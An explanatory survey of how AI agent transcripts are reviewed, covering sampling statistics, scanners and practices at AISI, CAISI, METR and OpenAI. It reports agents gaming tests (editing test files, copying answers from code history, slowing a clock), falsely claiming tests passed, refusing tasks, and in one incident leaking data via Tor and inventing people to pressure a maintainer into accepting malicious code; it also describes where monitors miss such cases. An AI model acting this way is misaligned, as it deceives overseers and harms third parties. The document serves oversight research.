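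Even the researchers changed their standard for judging the agent's work. They accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, and they adjusted the definition of success when a participant changed the task. During the second study, they realised that "insufficient information" was a valid verdict on several answers they had planned to classify as simply right or wrong.

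Khanna and colleagues told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, then scored them against a list of ten bugs. Some reports counted as false may have been fair criticisms of how the AI played. If so, precision was low partly because the participants' definition of a problem differed from the one used for scoring, and the participants were better reviewers than their scores suggest.

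A reviewer comparing the failure rates of two agents has to apply the same standard throughout, because loosening it halfway favours whichever agent they read second. Ordinary users don't have this constraint, and someone who orders a pizza can decide afterwards that garlic bread would be nice. The list of assumptions in the Microsoft display suggests a partial solution for reviewers. They can record what the agent assumed, such as that the family lives outside the state and pays the non-resident price, and postpone the verdict until the team decides whether that assumption is acceptable. If the team later changes its mind, it can update the verdicts without rereading the transcripts.

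### From a few runs to thousands

The tank-game experiment had 124 participants, and the other studies had between 8 and 65. Nearly all the sessions lasted about two hours or less. Most participants were students, researchers or employees of technology companies, and none of the studies tested people whose job is to review transcripts. Participants supervised three tasks at once in the first Microsoft study, but in the others they generally examined one run at a time. They never had to choose which of several thousand transcripts to open. The researchers also never trained or instructed an agent to hide what it had done, so reviewers looking for deception may do worse than these results suggest.

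Faults were also far more common than they usually are in practice. Half of the answers in the controlled Microsoft study were wrong, and participants knew to look for errors. With the old display, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 24 right ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. Under signal detection theory, if only 2% of runs were faulty, a reviewer with that sensitivity who tried to make as few errors as possible would catch only about 3% of the faulty ones. A reviewer who treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm would catch about 37%. These estimates rest on very small counts, and real reviewers don't follow the theory exactly, but the 54% catch rate in the study is no reason to expect the same in an audit.

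If reviewers somehow kept the habits they had in the study, false alarms would become the bigger problem. In the earlier example of 5,000 transcripts, they would catch about 54 of the 100 serious false reports and wrongly reject about 400 honest runs.

Researchers use so many faults because a study with rare faults would take too much reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 70% in the share of errors caught, they would need about 140 judgements of faulty runs for each display, assuming the judgements are independent. If only 2% of runs were faulty, people would have to judge 7,000 runs per display to reach that number. Even at four minutes each, that would take about 470 hours.

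## Measured comparisons of ways to pick transcripts

A reviewer who has time to read 150 of 5,000 transcripts needs a way to choose them. Dubois and colleagues give plenty of advice on this, but also say that much of what people know about analysing transcripts comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. Most of the few existing measurements either test a scanner against known cases or count how much someone must read before finding a first problem. None of them compares what several teams found after each picked transcripts from the same unread collection in a different way.

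### Reading at random

If a share p of transcripts contains a problem, the chance that n randomly chosen transcripts include no case of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one case needs this to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The reviewer needs about 150 transcripts at a prevalence of 2% and about 3,000 at 0.1%.

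The same formula gives an upper limit on prevalence. Someone who reads n random transcripts and finds no instances of a problem can be 95% confident that its prevalence is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Both results assume that the reader notices every problem in the transcripts they open. If they notice only a share s, the formulas become 3/(ps) and 3/(ns). In the foraging example, a reader who left each transcript after 5.7 minutes noticed 44% of problems. For that reader, finding no problems in 150 transcripts only shows that the prevalence is probably below 4.5%. Reading quickly can still make sense, because the limit falls as n × s rises, and the foraging rule for when to leave a transcript maximizes n × s per hour. But the reader needs to know s to calculate the limit, and few reviewers have measured it.

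Reviewing a random sample of transcripts can turn up problems that nobody thought to look for, but it takes a lot of reading and gives only a rough estimate of how common a problem is. Finding three cases in 150 transcripts suggests a prevalence of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%.

Problems can also cluster by user. In Transluce's analysis of real coding sessions, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which an agent weakened the review of its own work. A random sample still gives an unbiased estimate for that collection, but the estimate could be badly wrong for other users. A reviewer who wants breadth can draw a few sessions at random from each user or task.

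### Scores, lengths and errors

Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some runs from every score category, including those that only just passed or failed, and runs of tasks on which repeated attempts got very different scores. They also recommend reading runs that hit a limit or had tool errors, and runs by agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They include passes after suspiciously few actions because the agent may have found a shortcut. To cover more transcripts, they suggest reading only the start and end of some. In the invented run, a reviewer who did this would see the instruction and the false report but not the edit to the test file, and would have no particular reason to doubt the report.

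Kirgis and colleagues found many of the faulty airline tasks by looking at scores. METR found cases of reward hacking for *MALT* (2025), its collection of labelled transcripts, by investigating odd scores and searching for keywords. Neither group measured how many problems it would have found in the same time by reading transcripts at random. METR also warns that, because of how it chose runs, the frequency of problems in the collection is meaningless as an estimate of how common they are.

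A single statistic can sometimes flag a suspicious submission before anyone reads a transcript. The maintainers of SWE-bench (2025), a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs, checked how often each submission's fixes were identical to the official ones. On the 500-task version, the average was 6.7% and the highest 13%, apart from one submission with 78.7%. Someone still has to read transcripts to learn how the matches came about, and the check would have missed an agent that copied the answer and renamed a variable.

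Users' reactions are another cue. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Reviewers who read only these conversations would need to read about half as much per problem found, but they would miss most problems. If the cue marks 10% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a problem, they contain only 18% of all problems. The cue is also weakest when an agent successfully deceives its user, because that user may be happy.

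### Problems behind a passing score

A reviewer who opens only failed runs will miss any agent that passed by cheating. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models and kept the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed. Two of the researchers then inspected a report of the commands, files and network addresses that the agent had used.

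| What the agent did in at least one of the three runs | Combinations, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Did something unrelated to the task | 16 |
| Ignored some or all of the guidance supplied with the task | 14 |
| Read the test files used for grading | 6 |
| Ran the benchmark's own solution script | 2 |

The first row includes the third. All six cases of reading the test files involved DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had 27 of the combinations. Many of the other cases are mild, such as a web search that the task didn't call for. One mild case could still matter to an evaluator. An agent asked to find fabricated entries in a bibliography judged them by their odd-looking reference numbers after its look-ups failed, and it happened to be right.

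Some problems don't appear in the transcript, so no way of picking transcripts will reveal them. If an agent runs a script that uploads the user's private keys, the transcript may show only one harmless-looking command. AgentSpy instead records what the operating system does while the agent runs. In a test with five kinds of malicious instruction, its fixed rules caught 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out and raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. By the rule of three, 32 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, which would be far too high for screening large numbers of runs. All four missed attacks were of one kind, in which a script added an outside address to the project's settings but nothing was sent there.

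### The agent's own summary

The closing message is the quickest part of a transcript to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the recorded actions in 5,851 coding sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

That figure is low partly because of how the researchers counted. They matched each claim to at most one action, so a message saying "I updated all the tests" after ten edits would count as covering one of them. A typical session had four claims and 59 actions, so the claims could cover at most 7% of the actions, however complete the message was. In a second measurement, the researchers gave a language model only the message and asked it to list the types of action behind it. The lists scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. This measurement doesn't depend on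 matching claims to actions, and it also suggests that the messages leave out most of the process.

A reviewer can't pick out troubled sessions by looking for thin summaries, because the summaries of those sessions are barely thinner than others. Where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the summary left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

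Checking an agent's claims against its actions looks more promising. The researchers examined 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and found no supporting action for 63 of them. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", although it had only searched the test files for text without running them. These were the harder claims, so 63 in 99 is not the error rate for summaries in general. A language model doing the same check accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, so a team that plans to use a model for this should first measure how often it accepts unsupported claims.

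Part of the check needs no judgement. A script can list every run in which the agent reports passing tests but ran no tests after its last edit. It would not list the invented run, because the agent did run the tests. A reviewer would have to notice the word "skipped" in the result.

### Scanners and the queue they produce

Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, software that can search for text patterns or ask a language model a question about each transcript. Users can limit a scan to certain transcripts or message types and compare the results with their own labels.

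Text patterns work best on things that must appear in a fixed form. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used them to find commands that are hard to undo, such as recursive deletions, and got 1,148 matches among 355,942 actions. Someone could read all the matches in a few days. Patterns work less well for detecting intentions. METR's search terms for cheating included "hack" and "patch", but programmers often use "patch" for honest fixes.

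Even a good language-model scanner produces a long queue when problems are rare. If d is the share of problems it detects and f the share of clean transcripts it wrongly flags, then

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies this to 100,000 transcripts. The lower two rows use METR's reported figures for its best reward hacking scanner, which caught 87% of cases with a false alarm rate of 5%.

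| Prevalence | Detected | False alarm rate | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 87% | 5% | 87 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1 in 50 | 87% | 5% | 1,740 | 4,900 | 26% |

At 8% precision, the reviewer opens about 12 transcripts per real problem instead of 1,000. To shorten the queue, a team should reduce false alarms first. In the top row, perfect detection would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

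Transluce did this with a second model. Whenever the first model flagged a transcript as severe, the second argued for innocence and then decided whether to overturn the verdict. If a second check like this removed 90% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 10% of the real problems, the queue in the top row would shrink from 1,089 transcripts to about 181, of which 81 would be real problems. But a second check of flagged transcripts can't recover problems the first model missed. Transluce also concentrated on avoiding false alarms, and found it hard to catch agents that mislead by leaving something out, because that requires checking the entire transcript. Its 1.8% rate for severe overselling may therefore be too low.

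METR's scanners missed some cases that a person would call obvious. In one, the agent had to make a program run faster. It replaced the clock with one that ran at a thousandth of normal speed and said so in a code comment. The scanner, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and praised its legitimate improvements. METR found several of these missed runs by other methods, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

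Detection also depends on what text the scanner is given. METR splits long transcripts into pieces and repeats the first five messages at the start of each piece. In the invented run, the scanner would then have the user's instruction along with the edit to the test file. Access to the agent's recorded reasoning made little difference in detecting reward hacking but helped noticeably in detecting deliberate underperformance, which may leave no trace in the agent's actions.

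Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, set a harder test. They planted 500 changes in software projects, each of which altered documented behaviour while all the existing tests still passed. For example, a program might accept an answer with a similar meaning where the specification required an exact match. They also cut off 100 real sessions before the user objected to a decision, and asked models to find that decision. They tested eight recent models on both the original material and a version that grouped related evidence together. The grouping helped in most cases, but no model scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any measure for the planted changes, or above 0.61 for the real sessions. A scanner with scores like these can suggest where to read, but an empty result is weak evidence that there are no problems.

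### Asking questions of a whole collection

Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts, lets a reviewer build a search from several questions. A query first selects transcripts, such as 100 failed runs. A language model then reads each one and answers a question, for example, whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A further step can sort the answers by cause.

The same tool can compare two models on identical tasks. The query picks tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails, and the language model describes how the two runs differ. Transluce used this method to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Because both runs attempt the same task, its difficulty can't explain the difference. But the comparison finds only behaviour that changes the score, so it misses tasks that one model solves honestly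 and the other passes by cheating.

Later questions can therefore search only the transcripts that the first query returned, so if those are all failures, no later question can reveal a fraudulent pass. The reviewer also has to think of a question, though a broad one can turn up unexpected results. Docent showed that GPT-4o, after failing repeatedly at a hacking exercise, started writing nonsense about "chestnut facts", which hardly anyone would have searched for.

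Some runs are now so long that a reviewer who has picked a transcript still has to decide which parts to read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined one such run, in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper with 79 sub-agents. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, which would take about 680 hours to read at an ordinary pace. Their tool labels each of the main agent's 580 outputs and puts them on a timeline, alongside messages from the human operator and the launch of each sub-agent. A reviewer can click a label to see the original text.

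The labelling model marked only two of the 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the model may have missed some that came up during other work, since it could give each output only one label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that something didn't happen. The model labelled every output five times and gave the same label each time for about 82% of them. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but a model can make the same mistake five times. The researchers didn't test whether reviewers find more problems when they use the timeline.

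### Comparing one group of runs with another

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for reviewers who don't yet know what to look for. It is based on the idea that misbehaviour is often concentrated in one model or benchmark. The tool looks for actions that are unusually common in one group of runs, and a person then decides whether they are a problem.

It first splits the transcripts into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out file and project names. Searches for a function in two different programs should therefore get nearly the same summary. A second model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and a standard technique called t-SNE uses these to place every action on a flat map, with similar actions close together.

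For each group g, the tool then estimates the density f_g(x), which is roughly the share of the group's actions that lie near point x on the map. With K groups, the density difference is

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − (sum of f_h(x) over all other groups h) / (K − 1)

The difference is the group's density minus the average density of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the density around "look through old versions of the code" is 0.12 for one model and 0.02 and 0 for two others. The difference for the first model is 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11, so that part of the map turns red. Running tests is far more common, but its densities might be 0.30, 0.29 and 0.33, which gives a difference of −0.01, so it doesn't stand out.

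Reviewers can explore the map or follow a suggested reading order. The tool chooses each next action by multiplying a weight that rises with Δ by the action's distance from the nearest one already chosen. This gives the reviewer examples from different distinctive areas instead of near-copies of the first one.

The tool led researchers to a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a software library and asks agents to rewrite it. The benchmark's makers had left the project's history in place, so an agent could look up the original code. The map showed a cluster of history commands for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, and when the researchers opened a few, they saw the agent copying the answer. After the history was removed, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each of those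 four probably lost two tasks out of 16. Chance could explain some of those smaller losses, but it is unlikely to explain MiniMax-M2.5's loss of five tasks.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case, both for Commit0 and for two collections with known cheating. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the data.

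| Collection | Cheating | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5 | Copying code from the project's history | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 | Changing tests on unsolvable tasks | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, iQuest-Coder | Finding the official fix in the history | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, reading examples from the densest parts of the model's own map worked almost as well, probably because the cheating formed a tight cluster. On Commit0, almost any way of choosing what to read would have found the exploit. In random order, the first hit came after six actions on average, which means that about one in six of MiniMax-M2.5's actions involved the exploit, so someone who read a dozen at random would have had a nearly 90% chance of seeing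 it.

These figures measure how soon a reviewer reaches a first case, not recall. A reviewer who finds one kind of cheating at rank 1 may still miss three other kinds, and the ranking doesn't show how many cases remain. The measurement also starts from the group known to contain the cheating. Someone comparing ten models without that knowledge would have to read a few actions from each.

The ranks also rest on the assumption that a reviewer will recognise the problem on sight. In the measurements, a fixed rule identified the cheating, and in the case studies the researchers did the reviewing themselves. They needed less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions for each discovery, but they are specialists in reward hacking. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 a history look-up, it described the action as "a routine investigation step" and revised that assessment only after reading a report about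 the exploit. A tired reviewer might well make the same mistake. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving the ranked actions to people who don't know what is in them.

Hodoscope needs a second group of runs, and it loses its advantage if every group misbehaves equally often. It can also miss one-off events, such as a single deleted database, because they don't form a cluster. To find these, a reviewer might compare a run with other attempts at the same task. Bühler and colleagues compared three runs of one task with sets that included a run of a different task. In 92% of comparisons, the runs of the same task were more alike in their commands, files and network addresses. A run that differs sharply from others of the same task may therefore be worth opening, although the researchers didn't test whether such runs contain more problems.

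Adding newly discovered examples to a scanner's instructions can improve the scanner or make it worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of several scanners. At a false alarm rate of 5%, GPT-4.1 caught 44% of cases, up from 36%, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini caught only 58%, down from 86%. They suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus on those particular tricks. A team that updates its scanner after every discovery should therefore retest it on older cases.

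### Estimating what a review missed

The most direct way to estimate missed problems is to read a random sample of the transcripts the review left unread. In the earlier example, a scanner flagged 200 of 5,000 transcripts, and 60 of these contained a serious false report. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of the 4,800 unflagged transcripts and finds two more. The estimate is then 2/300 × 4,800 = 32 missed cases, which gives a recall of 60/92, or 65%. Because the reviewer found only two, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 115 missed cases, so recall could be between 34% and 94%. Even this imprecise estimate takes 50 hours of reading, at ten minutes per transcript.

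Finding no cases in the 300 would be more informative, because the rule of three would put the prevalence in the unflagged pile below 1%. At most 48 cases would therefore have been missed, and recall would be at least 56%.

Reviewers can learn more in the same hours by sampling most heavily where missed cases are likely, as Blair and Maron did with the lawyers' documents, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Transcripts that scored just below a scanner's threshold seem a natural choice, but there may be few of them, because METR found that its scanners rarely gave scores between the two extremes. Reviewers could instead sample heavily from transcripts with keyword matches or odd scores. The sample should always include some transcripts without any warning sign, or the estimate will leave out problems that don't produce one.

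METR's own collection contains 8,229 runs that nobody checked thoroughly and that METR presumes to be harmless. Based on the runs that people did check, METR estimates that 6% of these "harmless" labels are wrong, which would mean about 490 missed cases. That is nearly three times the roughly 170 cases that reviewers had confirmed among runs where nobody had told the agent to misbehave. Some of the 490 may be minor, since METR's labels also cover things like solving a puzzle by brute force.

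Two independent reviews of the same transcripts offer another estimate, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. If the first review finds A problems, the second finds B, and C of them are the same, then

total ≈ A × B / C

Suppose the first reviewer finds 50 problems and the second finds 40, with 25 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, and so probably about half of all problems, which puts the total at about 80. Together they found 65, so about 15 are still missing.

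This works only if a problem found in one review is no more likely than any other to be found in the other review. In practice, some problems are easier for everyone to find. If there are 60 easy problems that each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 40 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time, each reviewer will find about 52, with about 39 in common. The formula then gives a total of 70. The two reviewers have found about 65 between them, so they would believe they had missed five when they had missed 35.

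Two people with the same training and instructions are likely to share blind spots like these, as are two scanners built on the same model. Pairing a scanner with a person who reads random transcripts should give a more accurate estimate. Reviewers also need to confirm each problem before counting it, because they seldom raise the same false alarms. If each reviewer in the first example had added ten false alarms of their own, the estimate would have risen from 80 problems to 120.

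## Transcript review at evaluation institutes and AI companies

Evaluation institutes and AI companies routinely review transcripts, and several have published accounts of how they do it. These accounts are good evidence of how much material there is, who reads what, and which problems staff have found, but poor evidence of how many problems staff have missed. An organisation can only estimate that number by going back to read what the first review passed over.

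### Reading first and counting afterwards

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had nine models from two developers attempt each of 71 hacking exercises ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Researchers first read some of the failed attempts at ten of the exercises, looking for signs that an agent had failed for reasons other than lack of skill. They then used simple counts to measure how common each fault was.

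| What researchers noticed while reading | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B4 kept refusing | Length and content of its transcripts | About 30% had roughly 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in those were refusals |
| B5's transcripts contained policy warnings from its developer | Keyword matches | 31% contained a warning |
| B2 and B3 often needed a reminder to continue | Share of messages with a tool call | Below 75% for both, and for B1 |
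| A1, B2 and B3 gave up in long speeches | Message length and tool calls | Median of nearly 1,000 characters, against 100 or fewer for the other models, with few tool calls around the long messages |
| Some models seldom used their reasoning mode | Reasoning tokens | Developer A's reasoning models hardly used any, although AISI had set reasoning to "high" |

B4's refusals were easy to find by counting its calls to the tool for submitting answers, which agents could use without limit. B4 submitted apologies, and each time the software replied that the answer was wrong, B4 apologised again. It called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The shorter summary from the AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions an agent that refused in 10% of its attempts, but B4's rate was about three times as high. AISI couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the exercises it hadn't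 really tried.

Keyword searches don't work well for an agent that gives up politely, so AISI also had GPT-4.1 check messages in some of the transcripts for statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided". Each check of 90 failed attempts cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts once would cost up to £2,130, but probably less because the 90 were among the longest.

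The scanner was more reliable when given one message at a time than when given a whole transcript. It covered only what the agents wrote to the user, not their tool calls or recorded reasoning. In the invented run, its input would have included the closing message that all tests passed, but not the edit that disabled one of them. Researchers spot-checked its answers but didn't measure its error rate.

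The hand reading has a larger gap because the researchers started with failures, so they could easily have missed an agent that cheated its way to a pass. They also had no fixed procedure for choosing transcripts or recording their contents, so they can't put an upper limit on how common an unnoticed fault might be. AISI lists this among the study's limitations. It also doesn't know how many more exercises the agents would have solved without the faults it found.

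### Checking successes, and an alarm from elsewhere

AISI now checks successes too. According to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the results. To the best of AISI's knowledge, none of those results include successful cheating. That is reassuring about the kinds of cheating its staff can recognise, but they could have missed other kinds.

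AISI also used a language-model scanner to count attempts at cheating in its hacking exercises. All five models tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. It estimated how often the scanner misses cheating by testing it on cases that people had found by hand. This probably underestimates the misses, because the test leaves out cheating that people overlooked, which may well be harder for a scanner to find too.

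Asking the agents about their cheating would not have saved reviewers much reading. The agents described it as wrong less than half the time, and their recorded reasoning often didn't mention it.

In July 2026, AISI learned of a much more serious problem through a security alert, without anyone reading a transcript. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation with 122 runs on simulated computer networks, in which the agents had access to the real internet. On 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff opened the agent's records within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

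Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs using scanners and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine affected runs were from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. A reviewer who read ten of those 43 at random would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the nine. Finding the behaviour therefore doesn't seem to have required much luck or an enormous amount of reading. However, it had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the runs for it as they happened.

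AISI is now building monitoring that can block such actions during a run, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that staff may have missed. The audit is a good test of the earlier reviews because the auditors know about a kind of problem that the first reviewers had little reason to expect.

### The US center's search for cheating

CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, searched transcripts from past evaluations for cheating that nobody had been looking for at the time. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as an agent exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works, in a way that makes the result invalid.

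The scanner in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) consists of three language models that judge each transcript separately. Each model receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The list ends with an "other" category. For each possible case of cheating, a model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

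CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a scanner that flags far too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. Staff read what the early versions flagged and tightened the definitions before relying on the scanner. They found unclear rules by looking at cases where the three models disagreed. They used the message numbers to go straight to the suspicious passages, and kept their verdicts to test later versions.

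CAISI had people confirm each case of successful cheating. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent solved the task by cheating. Hamin and Edelman describe these shares as lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
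| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code only for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI reports that five models attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once each, and that seven of those 2,490 runs succeeded by cheating. It warns that spot-checking may miss behaviour this rare. A reviewer choosing transcripts at random would have to read about 870 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven. At the rate of attempted cheating that AISI found for GPT-5.4, reading 20 would give the same chance of finding an attempt.

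The human check removed false alarms from the table, but it couldn't restore cases that the scanner had dropped. Averaging three models' verdicts makes dropped cases more likely. If a model that finds nothing counts as zero, a case that one model rates 10 and the other two miss averages 3.3, which is below the threshold. For an audit, it might work better to have a person review any case that even one model rates highly.

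Failed attempts were much more common than successes. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models sometimes edited the test files, for example to skip a failing test, as in the invented run. The benchmark restores its original tests before grading, so these edits earned no points and are not in the table. Counting only successes is right for checking whether the scores are valid, but anyone judging whether the agents can be trusted with a real code base should count the failed attempts too.

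Some of the successful cheats did not break any rule the agents had seen, because CAISI had never told them not to look up Cybench answers online. CAISI has since added that rule and clarified others. It found that clearer instructions also reduced false alarms from the scanner. In its evaluations, coding agents now work offline, while hacking agents can install software and visit approved sites.

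CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and it learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they hadn't. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the center contributed its lessons to the guide by Dubois and colleagues, which it wrote jointly with the UK institute and other evaluators.

### A thousand alerts from tens of millions of runs

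The institutes review batches of test runs, but OpenAI has to monitor agents that its own staff use all day. In March 2026 it described a scanner, built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, that examined coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that tens of millions of runs over five months produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour.

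If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the 1,000 alerts that people reviewed represent one run in 20,000. They reviewed about ten alerts per working day, compared with the 65 to 70 documents a day that the two Fort Hood reviewers had to get through. Even at an hour per alert, one person could review all 1,000 in little more than half a working year. Human reading time is therefore no longer the bottleneck, and whether reviewers find a problem depends almost entirely on which runs the scanner passes on.

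By October, OpenAI had added more automated steps before human review. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers that precede the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The layers are meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse, whereas the March system examined sessions that had already ended.

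Extra layers can reduce the number of false alarms that reach people, but each layer can also miss real problems. If four layers each decide what the next one sees, and each lets through 95% of real problems, then 81% of them reach a person. If the layers can raise alarms independently, adding one can only increase the share of real problems that reach a person. A company that publishes its alert volumes should therefore also explain how its layers are connected.

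The person who receives an alert still has to work out what happened. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's documentation for outside developers, a flag means that an agent's actions need review, not that the agent necessarily went against its instructions. In one case from OpenAI's March account, an automated process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began writing messages that told the "user" to delete security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. A reviewer could also read it as an attempt to make the questions stop, and the transcript alone may not show which reading is right.

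Some investigations are published. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment, and came with six reports. The reports show that the behaviour occurred, and other teams can search their own transcripts for it. But the framework is voluntary and OpenAI chooses what to publish, so six reports in six months doesn't show how often its models misbehave.

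Alert counts are also unreliable for comparing companies. A company with 1,000 alerts may have better-behaved agents than one with 5,000, or its scanner may miss more problems.

### How developers check their own agents

In March, OpenAI also compared its scanner's findings with reports from employees who worked alongside the agents. It said the scanner had caught everything they reported, as well as behaviour that nobody had reported. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely developers watch their agents.

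Developers don't seem to watch AI assistants very closely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with seventeen developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review. They also cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output. This resembles the vigilance decrement, though four people are too few to show that the cause is the same. The interviews also rely on developers' accounts of their own habits, and if developers exaggerate, it is probably about how careful they are.

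Spot-checking makes sense for someone who has delegated a task to save time, but it can easily miss a particular action. The coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed average about 60 tool calls. A developer who checks ten of them at random has only about a 17% chance of seeing any particular one, while reading all 60 would use up much of the time saved by delegating.

Developers can do better by looking where problems tend to leave traces. In the invented run, the agent changed only two files, so a glance at the list would have shown that one was a test. Checking that list would not reveal an agent that had read a password file and changed nothing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also mention a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The method had more effect on how many problematic actions people were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

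OpenAI's staff may know more than most developers about how agents go wrong, but they have the same reason to save time. Their reports probably overrepresent problems that interrupted their work or left something visibly broken.

### What employee reports show about recall

A scanner that catches every reported case has passed a real test, since it could have failed. The strength of the test depends partly on the number of reports. If employees reported n problems and the scanner caught them all, then recall r for problems of that kind is, with 95% confidence, at least

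r = 0.05^(1/n)

With ten reports, this is 74%. With 50 reports, it is 94%.

The recall estimate applies only to the kind of problem employees report, and that limit matters more than the number. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 problems, 100 are obvious and 900 are subtle. The scanner catches all the obvious ones and a tenth of the subtle ones, or 190 in total. Employees report 20 problems, all obvious. Because the scanner caught all 20, an estimate based on the overlap between the two sets would suggest that it had missed nothing, but its actual recall is 19%.

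The comparison is better evidence about the employees than about the scanner. In the invented case, employees reported 20 of the 190 problems that the scanner found, or about 11%. Whatever the real figures at OpenAI, the scanner found behaviour that employees hadn't reported, which a company relying on staff reports would have missed. That is a good reason to have a scanner, but it doesn't show how well the scanner works.

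OpenAI's October account lists further tests of the system, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents, much like employee reports, include only problems that someone or something noticed. Simulated attacks can be made as hard to notice as their designers want, but they cover only what the designers thought of. An audit of current traffic could find problems that nobody had noticed or imagined.

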